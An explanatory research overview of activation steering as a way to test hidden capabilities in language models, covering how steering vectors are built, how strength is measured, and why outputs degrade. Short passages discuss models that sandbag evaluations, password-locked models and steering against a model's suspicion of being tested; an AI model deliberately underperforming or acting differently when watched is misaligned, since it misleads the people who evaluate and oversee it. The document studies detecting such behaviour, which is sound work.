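# Coherence loss and off-target effects when activation steering is used to test for a capability

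## What is activation steering, and how can it test for a capability?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside the model while it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's weights, which are the values set by training. Most people use steering to change a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) lists refusal, hallucination and sycophancy among the targets so far. Some evaluators instead use steering as a test. When they suspect that a model can do something that no prompt has brought out, they steer it towards doing that and check whether the ability appears. A negative result is hard to interpret because steering also affects the model in other ways, sometimes badly enough to ruin its output.

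### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in early steering work, the stream has 1,600 numbers per token; in large models it can have tens of thousands.

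A researcher can add to this sum too. Later layers have no separate channel for the addition, so they process it along with everything else, and, as Elhage and colleagues note, information stays in the stream unless some layer actively deletes it. The usual form of steering is therefore a single line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. The steering vector v sets the direction of the change, and the steering strength α sets its size. The remaining layers then process h′ instead of h. The choice of layer and token positions varies between papers. *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering towards several values at once, adds the vector at every step of generation. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds it only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way up the model.

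The usual reason to expect a sensible effect from adding a fixed vector is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. If they do, moving activations along the right direction should make a concept more present. Steering results support this hypothesis but don't prove it.

### Where the steering vector comes from

The simplest way to make a steering vector is to take two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract the model's activations on one from its activations on the other. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, did this with the prompts "Love" and "Hate". Without steering, their model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. When they added the love-minus-hate vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

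A steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts also captures many incidental differences between them. In 2024, Nina Rimsky and colleagues extended the method to many prompts under the name Contrastive Activation Addition, and most later work follows them. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines the vector v in the standard way, as the mean activation over prompts that show the concept minus the mean activation over prompts that don't. Researchers call this a difference of means.

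Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. Two prompts that show the concept give the activations (4, 2) and (6, 4), whose mean is (5, 3). Two prompts that lack it give (1, 0) and (3, −2), whose mean is (2, −1). The steering vector is then

v = (5, 3) − (2, −1) = (3, 4)

and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If a new prompt produces h = (2, 1), steering with α = 1 moves it to (5, 5), and α = 2 moves it to (8, 9).

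The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the honest examples are also longer than the dishonest ones, v will partly represent length as well as honesty. The choice of negative examples therefore also affects v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish a contrastive set, whose prompts express the opposite concept, from a random set, whose prompts lack the concept. The two generally give different vectors for the same target.

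Difference of means requires someone to decide in advance what to contrast. The main alternative, the sparse autoencoder, does not. This is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of feature values, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where x is the activation, b a constant vector, fᵢ the value of feature i and dᵢ that feature's direction. The training penalises reconstruction error and also penalises large feature values, which leaves most features at zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the company Anthropic. On average fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction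 explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so a fair amount of what the model computes may lie outside the dictionary.

A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is active and gives it a label. Steering along a feature's direction is called feature steering. When Templeton and colleagues set the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, the model started to identify itself as the bridge. Some labels are less dependable, because a label describes the contexts in which a feature is active, and Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) points out that these contexts need not match the feature's effect on the output.

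Researchers have not settled which source of vectors works better. Templeton and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features with difference-of-means vectors on seven concepts, building the latter from only a handful of examples. The difference-of-means vectors steered about as well as the features for two concepts and failed to steer usefully for the other five. But feature steering had already worked on all seven concepts, which biases the comparison in its favor. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

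Studies also measure α in different units, so a value such as "α = 5" means little unless the reader knows which study it came from. In the example above, α = 1 moves the activation by 5 because v has length 5. If v had first been scaled to length 1, the same α would move the activation by 1. *Steering Awareness* leaves its vectors at their natural length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the push in proportion to the size of each token's own activation, and Templeton and colleagues use multiples of a feature's highest observed value. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports the push relative to the typical size of the residual stream at the layer in question, which is probably the best basis for comparing models.

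### Adding, setting and zeroing

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it started. A different operation sets the activation's position along the direction to a chosen value. Write u for v scaled to length 1, which in the example is (0.6, 0.8). The coordinate of h along u is the dot product h·u, and setting it to a target t means

h′ = h − (h·u)u + tu

The first subtraction removes the activation's component along u, and the last term sets that component to t. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set t to the average coordinate along u in a reference condition where the model performs well. Zeroing is the special case t = 0, which removes the component without replacing it.

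In the two-number example, the average coordinate is 5.4 for prompts with the concept and 0.4 for prompts without it. The table shows what each operation does to two starting points.

| Operation | From (2, 1), coordinate 2 | From (−5, 0), coordinate −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Add v with α = 1 | (5, 5), coordinate 7 | (−2, 4), coordinate 2 |
| Set the coordinate to 5.4 | (4.04, 3.72), coordinate 5.4 | (0.04, 6.72), coordinate 5.4 |
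| Set the coordinate to 0 | (0.8, −0.6), coordinate 0 | (−3.2, 2.4), coordinate 0 |

Addition overshoots the concept's average from the first starting point and falls short of it from the second, while setting reaches it from both. Zeroing removes the concept here only because the "without" average is near zero. In a real model, the state an evaluator wants may be far from zero, and Le and colleagues found that zeroing often failed in such cases.

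Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature, which is a form of setting. They left the other features and the reconstruction error unchanged, so the stream moved along the feature's direction by the difference between the feature's target and current values. *AxBench* instead adds the feature's direction directly in its main results. Both operations are called feature steering, but a failure with one does not necessarily occur with the other.

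### Capability, performance and elicitation

A capability is something a model can do, while performance is what it did on a particular run. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition on which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky's 1965 separation of competence from performance in linguistics, and either can occur without the other. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who performs well by cheating and a knowledgeable student who freezes in the exam. According to the same paper, language model researchers apply the distinction almost exclusively to successes. They ask whether a good score reflects competence, but rarely whether a model that scored badly is competent anyway.

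Not everyone accepts that the distinction between competence and performance fits language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) cites the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so a failure is a failure of competence. The paper itself suggests locating competence in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and performance in its answers to prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example that fits this suggestion. A model that cannot reply in the format a psychological test requires may still give the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one. The dispute may matter less to an evaluator than it seems, because a model that solves a problem under one prompt and fails it under another can solve the problem, whether or not the failure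 is called one of competence.

Elicitation is any attempt to get a model to perform as well as it can. Methods include better prompts, worked examples, further training (fine-tuning) and steering. Steering is less likely than fine-tuning to teach the model something new, which is an advantage here. Fine-tuning on correct answers might add knowledge, but a steering vector is the same for every question and can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of different ones. If the steered model starts answering them correctly, the knowledge was most likely already in its weights.

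A capability test has to measure what the model does on the task, because finding a related feature does not show that the model has the capability. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and for producing weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

### Why steer at all?

Prompting is easier and more familiar than activation steering, but an evaluator might still choose steering, partly because prompts can fail for trivial reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists prompt format, tokenization, context length and output constraints among the things that affect performance, and a model may also misread an instruction or not follow it. Turner and colleagues observe that telling a model to think step by step raises its scores on a range of benchmarks, although the instruction supplies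 no information about the task. They infer that there is an "elicitation overhang", a set of abilities that nobody yet knows how to bring out.

They also suspect that models have some abilities that no prompt can elicit. Their example is a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and mathematicians who write awkwardly. It may have the mechanisms for writing eloquently and for writing mathematics, yet assign eloquent mathematical prose a very low probability because its training data had none. Steering might activate both mechanisms at once. This is a conjecture, and their own experiments shifted topic, sentiment and toxicity, which does not show that steering can uncover a hidden skill.

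The most pressing reason to use steering is that a model's training may work against the prompt. *Activation Flow* (2026) explains that capability evaluations estimate what a model can do by asking it, and that decisions about releasing models rely on these estimates. A model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, will appear weaker than it is. To study this problem, researchers build locked models, which show a known capability only under a certain condition, such as a password in the prompt. Outside the laboratory, some models similarly withhold knowledge because of censorship. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) steers such models with an honesty vector computed from a single contrasting pair of responses, and searches over a range of strengths and layers for the best setting.

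Tests that only vary the prompt therefore give a lower bound on capability. Le and colleagues cite Che and others, who argue that tampering with weights or activations gives more conservative estimates, closer to an upper bound. But when tampering fails to uncover a capability, the result is an upper bound only if the tampering would have uncovered the capability had it been there.

### The problem with a failed attempt

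If a steered model still fails a task, it may lack the capability. The test may also have missed the capability because the steering vector pointed the wrong way or was applied too weakly. A third possibility is that steering damaged the model so badly that it could no longer do the task, or much else. When Templeton and colleagues clamped features to around a hundred times their highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. A model in that state would fail an arithmetic test, but that failure wouldn't show that it can't add. Milder damage is harder to spot, and a failing score looks the same whether the model is damaged or lacks the capability.

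A confound is a second factor that varies with the one under study and can produce the same result by itself. The side effects of steering are a confound because an evaluator who finds nothing will naturally raise α, which also increases the damage. A score that stays flat from the weakest push to the strongest may mean that the model lacks the capability. It may equally mean that the model has the capability but the evaluator went from too weak a push to too strong a one, skipping the usable range, where steering changes its target and leaves the rest of the model working.

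## How wide is the range of strengths in which steering works?

An evaluator who raises α needs to know at what value the damage begins. In October 2024, Anthropic published an early systematic measurement on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which all 29 features tested had roughly the same usable range. Later work on other models has mostly found narrower ranges, and in one case no usable range.

### The 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet

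The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration was based on a few conversations. Anthropic wanted to know whether feature steering would also change scores on standard tests, and what side effects it would have. The researchers chose 29 features from the dictionary that Templeton and colleagues had trained. Most concerned social bias, politics or neutrality, though the list included one for Asian food. They multiplied each feature's direction by a steering factor and added the result to the residual stream, trying nine factors between −20 and 20. A negative factor pushes the model away from the concept. The researchers describe the limits of this range as arbitrary.

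Anthropic's researchers tracked damage with two benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects with multiple-choice questions, and PubMedQA, which has questions about biomedical research. They estimated the model's accuracy from ten answers to each question. If the model has an even chance of getting a question right, the estimate for that question will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. Averaging over many questions removes much of this noise, but Anthropic still says it caused fluctuations in the curves near a factor of zero and warns that the study could have missed subtle effects.

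Accuracy on MMLU was highest for steering factors from −5 to 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was much the same on PubMedQA. The researchers called it the "sweet spot" and were surprised that all the features shared it.

Durmus and colleagues (2024) give examples of text produced at different steering strengths in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They steered the model with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" and asked it to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. At factor 0, the model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At factor 5, it completed the sentence with "she" and added a remark about nursing being a historically female profession. At factor 12, it never completed the sentence and instead produced a chatty paragraph, in mostly good English, about women in elementary teaching. The model stopped doing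 the task before its output stopped making sense, which matters for a capability test because the test measures whether the model can do the task.

### Side effects inside the range

Steering between −5 and 5 barely changed scores on the capability benchmarks, but it did change the models' answers on social and political topics. Anthropic ran the steered models on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias in question answering, and on multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. Raising the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature specifically about immigration changed that share by only 3.9%.

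An unchanged MMLU score therefore did not guarantee that the rest of the model was unchanged. Some features worked well, such as one labelled "multiple perspectives and balance", which lowered the age bias score by 17% at factor 5 without changing BBQ accuracy. A neutrality feature also lowered bias, but it slightly reduced BBQ accuracy within a range that had appeared safe on the other two benchmarks.

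Prompting also has off-target effects. Durmus and colleagues gave the unsteered model written opinions on abortion and measured its answers about immigration. It picked the anti-immigration option 16.3% of the time with a prompt that generally supported abortion rights and 51.45% of the time with one that generally opposed abortion. That gap is larger than the one the anti-abortion feature produced. Some of steering's apparent side effects may therefore come from an association between political views that the model learned from its training data, in which case any intervention that promotes one view would also promote the other. However, the experiment used only five prompts per topic, and the model picked the anti-immigration option 40.85% of the time with the most strongly pro-choice prompt, which doesn't fit a simple pattern.

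The researchers steered every token of the prompt, including the user's question, and they list this as a limitation because it may have changed how the model processed the question. A wrong answer at factor 10 could therefore mean that the model had lost the relevant knowledge or that it had misread the question. The researchers suggest steering only the response tokens, which would help to separate these two explanations.

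*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) raises a different objection, which is that the accuracy curves show where steering does no harm but not whether it has the intended effect there. A feature with hardly any influence on the model would pass the MMLU test because steering it would barely change accuracy. The objection is right about the curves taken alone, but the bias and abortion results answer it for some of the features, which clearly changed the model's choices between −5 and 5. The immigration feature, with its 3.9%, looks more like a feature with little influence. The usable range needs two boundaries, one where the target starts to respond and one where the damage becomes serious, and Anthropic's accuracy curves locate only the second.

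### When the two boundaries meet

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found that steering refusal worked only in a very narrow range of strengths. They asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, how to make a Molotov cocktail and identified the features that were active while it refused. They then tested whether clamping those features to high values would make the model refuse other dangerous requests, and one feature worked best. In preliminary tests, the model's text mostly began to change only at clamp values above 10, so they ran their main tests at 10 and 12.

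| Measure | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering the model towards refusal lowered its MMLU score by 10 points at a clamp value of 10 and by 33 points at 12. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so at 12 the model had lost most of its score above chance. O'Brien and colleagues checked for refusals and found none in any of the benchmarks, so refusals don't explain the drop. The steered model was much more likely to choose option C than any other. They also report that its text remained coherent overall.

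Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy instead of refusal in Phi-3 Mini could reduce accuracy even further, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. When the refusal experiment was repeated on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a clamp value of 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.8% to 80.0% and cut MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%, nearly the same loss as a value of 10 caused in Phi-3 Mini.

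O'Brien and colleagues call a strength of 10 the best balance for Phi-3 Mini, which shows that the end of the range is partly a choice. A developer who wants a safer chatbot might accept a ten-point loss, but an evaluator looking for a hidden ability in mathematics should be less willing to, because the loss is in the ability the test has to measure.

### What a default setting does

Many users will accept the strength their software chooses without ever searching for the right one. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a description such as "be funny", Auto Steer picks a set of sparse autoencoder features and sets how strongly to activate each one. The researchers tried 14 descriptions on 171 MMLU questions, asked the models to reason step by step, and had another model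 score the coherence of each response from 1 to 5.

In Llama 8B, Auto Steer reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 46.3% and coherence from 4.57 to 2.24. In the larger Llama 70B, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 73.4% and coherence from 4.95 to 3.89. Adding the description to the prompt instead did not reduce either model's accuracy, but it also changed the behaviour less. On another five-point scale, Llama 8B scored 2.78 with no intervention, 2.98 with the prompt and 3.34 with Auto Steer.

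Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the target. In Llama 8B, it was 60.8% with steering towards being concise, 32.2% towards being humorous, and 24.7% towards being educational, which is no better than guessing. Exam questions already call for concise and analytical answers, so steering towards those traits required little change. Part of the drop for other targets may come from formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the tag that marks the final answer. This matters little in practice for an evaluator, because a test that requires a tagged answer will record the same failure.

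This experiment can't show how wide the usable range is, because it used a single strength. A lower strength might have kept most of the behaviour with fewer side effects. Sprejer and colleagues note that the default strength may also explain why the smaller model degraded more, in which case Llama 70B's size may not have protected it. The study does show that a vendor's recommended setting can be well outside the range in which a capability test would be fair.

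### A sweep with one feature

Finding the range requires trying many strengths and measuring both the intended effect and the damage to the output at each. A public attempt to repeat the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, did this in detail with a feature for the Eiffel Tower in layer 15 of 32. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for referring to the Eiffel Tower, following the instruction, and fluency.

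Steering had no effect at low strengths. Over a narrow range of higher strengths, mentions of the tower rose while fluency and instruction-following fell abruptly. Above that range, the model repeated a single letter and stopped mentioning the tower. Measuring only mentions of the tower would therefore give a result near zero both when steering was too weak and when it was too strong. The threshold was reached when the steering vector was about half as long as a typical activation in that layer, and the best strength was about the same.

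Even there, the steered model averaged only 1.03 for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency on 400 fresh prompts. The experimenter combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero when any score is zero. The steered model averaged 0.44 on this combined measure, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model instructed to mention the tower. Lowering the randomness of word choice and penalising repetition made the steered answers more fluent without weakening the effect, so the upper end of the range depends on how the model generates text as well as on the steering vector.

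The best strength also changed from one question to the next. In early trials on the prompt "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model present itself as a large metal structure, and 11 gave repetitive gibberish. When asked for business ideas, the same model showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. Averaging a benchmark's hundreds of questions at one strength will therefore mix questions where steering was too weak with others where it was too strong. The average can look like a mild effect even if every question has some strength at which steering succeeds.

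Ronge and colleagues saw similar variation when they steered several features of Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of autoencoders. A coffee feature changed the model's answers at a coefficient of 2, a sadness feature at 10, and a feature for hypothetical phrases such as "would have" at 15. A feature for lists worked at 5 on one prompt, and they used 15 on another. Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic output, steering late layers had little effect, and steering middle layers gave the best compromise. They selected examples and did not measure systematically, so their results indicate how much the coefficient can vary but not how often it does.

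### A wide range, and a missing one

The most comfortable range in this literature comes from a study of logic. Language models, like people, tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. They may reject the valid argument that dolphins have fins, everything with fins lives in the desert, and therefore dolphins live in the desert. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to correct this in six open models of between 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each argument they prepared an abstract twin with letters in place of the nouns, and then moved the model's activations on the original towards the kind it produces on abstract arguments:

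h′ = (1 − α)h + αt

Here t is the target activation, and α ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which replaces the activation completely. The researchers increased the strength along the text, so that only the last token received the full α.

The researchers tested steering strengths in steps of 0.1 and found the best results between about 0.4 and 0.6. To check for damage, they measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts ordinary text badly. Perplexity rose by at most 5% at the best settings, and by more than 10% only at strengths of 0.8 and above. They scored each model by its accuracy, reduced in proportion to the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict. On English arguments, steering raised the six models' average score from 58.1 to 97.0 out of 100.

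Steering appeared less damaging when measured by perplexity than on other tests. On a multilingual version of MMLU, accuracy on factual subjects fell sharply as α rose, while accuracy on formal logic fell less. This is roughly what one would expect from an intervention meant to suppress the content of a text. A strength that is safe for testing a model's logic may therefore be too high for testing its knowledge of geography.

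The benefit also varied with language. Perplexity rose about equally in all the languages tested, but the average score in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu rose only from 52.0 to 68.4. Maraia and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to weaker representations of those languages, which steering can redirect but not improve.

This is not clear evidence of a hidden capability, because the steering may have supplied some of the answers. A fixed vector can hardly contain them, but Maraia and colleagues trained small networks to compute a separate target for each argument, using the correct labels (valid or invalid). The steered models then did better on English arguments than the unsteered models did on the abstract twins, by between 4% and 17%. Maraia and colleagues explain this as noise reduction, but the same result would be expected if the small networks had learned to recognise validity and were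 passing on some of the answer. The wide range of strengths may therefore be specific to this method, and a fixed vector might not work over as wide a range.

At the other extreme is an informal experiment on Google's Gemma 3 27B. To reduce how often the model chose to kill someone in test scenarios, the experimenter steered against features for the personal intent to murder. No strength brought the rate close to zero without significantly increasing broken responses. In the same model, steering against features for the suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour without causing any breakdown. The difference is hard to explain by model size or method, since both stayed the same. However, this is a single experiment, and a cleaner set of murder features might have worked over a wider range of strengths.

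### When the capability under test is noticing the steering

Experimenters usually steer a model to bring out an ability, which they then test with ordinary questions. A study that Anthropic announced in October 2025, under the title *Signs of introspection in large language models*, instead used steering to test whether a model can report on its own internal states. Asking the model is not enough, because it can produce a plausible description of those states without any access to them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore created a known state by adding the activation pattern of a concept to the model's activations, then checked whether the model noticed the concept and could name it.

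In this design, a very weak injection may leave the model nothing to detect, while a strong one may disrupt its answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, according to a summary in Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of research notes. A researcher who had picked one setting at random would probably have seen a lower rate and might have concluded that the ability was absent. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

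A later version of the test on Gemma 3 27B also depended on a search. The best setting was α = 4 at layer 37 of 62, which the experimenters used from then on. They counted the model as detecting injections only if it reported them more often than it did in control trials with no injection. Without this rule, steering that only made the model more inclined to say "yes" would look like introspection. They also ran trials in which they began the model's answer with words to the effect that it had noticed a thought, and left it to name the concept. This separates the ability to identify the concept from the willingness to say that something is there. Together, the two checks make a success at a suitable strength easier to interpret, but they can't make the test work at an unsuitable one.

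### Why the numbers can't be compared directly

The studies so far have reported strengths of 0.5, 2.5, 4, 5 and 12, and these numbers measure different things.

| Model and target | What the number means | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 29 features (Anthropic) | factor on an added feature direction | accuracy largely kept from −5 to 5 |
| Phi-3 Mini, refusal (O'Brien and colleagues) | value at which the feature is held | MMLU down 10 points at 10, 33 points at 12 |
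| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal (O'Brien and colleagues) | value at which the feature is held | MMLU down 9 points at 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Eiffel Tower | length of the added vector | best near half the typical activation length |
| Six models, logic (Maraia and colleagues) | fraction of the way to a target | best at 0.4 to 0.6, clear damage from 0.8 |

To compare them one has to ask how far each intervention moves the activation relative to the activation's own size. For the addition of a vector this relative strength is

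r = |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and ‖h‖ the typical length of the activations at the layer where the vector goes in. In the earlier example with v = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), the lengths are 5 and about 2.24, so α = 1 gives r ≈ 2.2, a push more than twice as long as the activation it disturbs. Rescaling v changes the α needed for this push but leaves r the same.

Dividing by activation size matters even within one model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical length of an activation is roughly equal to the layer number. A push of length 7.5 is therefore about one and a half times the length of the activation at layer 5, half at layer 15, and a quarter at layer 30. An evaluator who finds a good α at one layer and reuses it at another unintentionally changes the relative strength of the push.

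Comparing steering strength with activation length may also explain why the Golden Gate Bridge feature could be steered at a higher multiple of its highest observed value than the Eiffel Tower feature. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times that value, and Claude became obsessed with the bridge but stayed coherent. For the Eiffel Tower feature, the best strength was about twice the highest observed value of 4.77, and strengths above 20, about four times that value, almost always produced gibberish. Ten times 4.77 is about 48, more than three times the typical activation length at layer 15. If the bridge feature's highest value was smaller relative to the activations around it, the same multiple would have produced a much smaller relative change. Differences between the models could also be responsible.

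In the method of Maraia and colleagues, the size of the push is α times the distance between the current activation and the target. If the two have the same length, α = 0.5 moves the activation by 0.71 of its length when they are at right angles, but by only 0.22 when their cosine similarity is 0.9. The "half" in that study is therefore a different quantity from the "half" in the Eiffel Tower experiment, and the agreement between them is probably a coincidence. Clamping needs its own conversion because the size of the push changes from token to token.

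Relative strength makes comparison possible, but it doesn't predict the damage by itself. It leaves out the direction of steering and how many layers and tokens the experimenter steers. Maraia and colleagues changed five or six layers at once, while the Eiffel Tower sweep changed only one. Two steering vectors of equal size but different directions can also differ greatly in what they disrupt.

### What carries over to a new model

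Wherever researchers have tested a wide enough span of strengths, they have found that steering has no visible effect when it is too weak and ruins the output when it is too strong, probably because the later layers can absorb only a limited disturbance. Most studies have found a usable range in between, though it is often narrow. The target's response and the first losses can begin at almost the same strength, as in Phi-3 Mini.

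The position and width of that range have varied with the model, layer, feature and task, and in the Eiffel Tower trials with the individual prompt, so a range found in one setting can't be relied on in another. The main evidence for a more consistent range is Anthropic's finding that 29 features shared one, but it comes from one model, one set of autoencoders, and benchmarks that measured the damage from steering and not whether it succeeded. Half the typical activation length is a sensible strength to try first, but that figure comes from a single feature in a single layer, so other strengths are worth testing too.

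A search in large steps can therefore miss the strengths at which steering works. With the Eiffel Tower feature and the business question, steering worked at a strength of 11, which a jump from 8 to 25 would have skipped.

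## Why does the output break down as steering gets stronger?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied a simplified language model in which the effect of a steering vector on every token's probability can be calculated exactly. From it they derived much of the pattern seen when steering strength is varied. Their theory explains why the answer an evaluator wants can become more likely and then disappear as steering gets stronger. The theory leaves out most of what happens inside a real transformer, and researchers have proposed several other causes of damage in real models.

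### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model's vocabulary is divided into concepts, such as lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters. Each context (the text before the next token) contains tokens from only one concept, and every token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other concept. The model uses a table instead of a stack of layers to assign each context a vector h, and a matrix to turn h into a score for every token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match those in its training data.

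The steering vector is a difference of means between contexts that belong to the target concept (positive) and contexts that don't (negative). Because the matrix is linear, adding αv to h adds α times the corresponding difference in scores to each token's score. Scores are logarithms of probabilities, apart from a constant that the softmax removes, so the difference for a token z is

M(z) = (average of log p(z) over the positive contexts) − (average of log p(z) over the negative contexts)

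Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the log-odds of token z. A token with probability 0.10 in every positive context and 0.01 in every negative one has M = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. In the simplified model, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

Putting the steered scores through the softmax gives

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), and the division brings the total back to 1. A token with a positive M can still lose probability if other tokens grow faster, as the rate of change shows:

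dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z)·(M(z) − M̄)

Here M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token's probability rises only while its M is above this average. Steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average rises with α and eventually passes every value except the highest. Most tokens therefore become more likely up to a single peak and then less likely. The tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability until they make up nearly all of the output, while those with the lowest M lose probability throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it.

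### The correct answer and the slogan

To illustrate the formula with a made-up example, suppose the next token should answer a question. The correct token has probability 0.20 and M = 1. A slogan that the model associates even more strongly with the target has probability only 0.01 but M = 2. All other tokens together have probability 0.79 and M = 0.

| α | Correct token | Slogan token | All others | Average M |
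|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 2.2 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 2.0 |

The correct token's probability rises until the average M reaches 1, at α ≈ 2.2, then falls as probability shifts to the slogan. An evaluator who tried only α = 0, 4 and 8 would record probabilities of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.01 for the correct token. They would see only a small increase, even though steering at α ≈ 2.2 more than doubles the probability.

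The steering strength at which the correct token peaks depends on the question. If the slogan starts at a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with the difference going to the other tokens, the correct token peaks at about 0.92 when α ≈ 4.5. At that strength, the correct token in the original example has fallen to 0.18, below where it started. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the peak varies with the context in this way and suggest adapting α to the prompt. This may be why the Eiffel Tower feature needed a different strength for each question.

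### The concept, and the rest of the model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also added up the probabilities of all tokens in a concept. In the simplified model, the total for the target concept always rises with α, along an S-shaped curve. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its total goes to zero under strong steering in either direction. Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier predicted that the probabilities of other concepts would stay constant, but they assumed that the directions of different concepts are at right angles.

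Steering can raise the total probability of a concept while the score falls. In the example, the correct token and the slogan both belong to the target concept. Their combined probability rises from 0.21 to 0.77 at α = 2.2 and almost 1 at α = 8, where the probability of the correct token is close to zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing α by first finding the largest strength that doesn't cause obvious degeneration, then picking the strength below it at which the concept is most present, subject to a limit on lost quality. That is sensible if the goal is a joyful chatbot, but an evaluator testing for a capability needs to choose α by whether the answers are correct.

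To describe damage to the model as a whole, the theory uses cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in a text. Lower values mean better predictions. For small α, steering increases it by approximately

ΔCE ≈ ½·α²·Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. Since the formula has no term proportional to α, weak steering costs very little, and doubling α quadruples the cost. The variance in the three-token example is about 0.19, which gives a cost of 0.001 at α = 0.1 and roughly 0.1 at α = 1.

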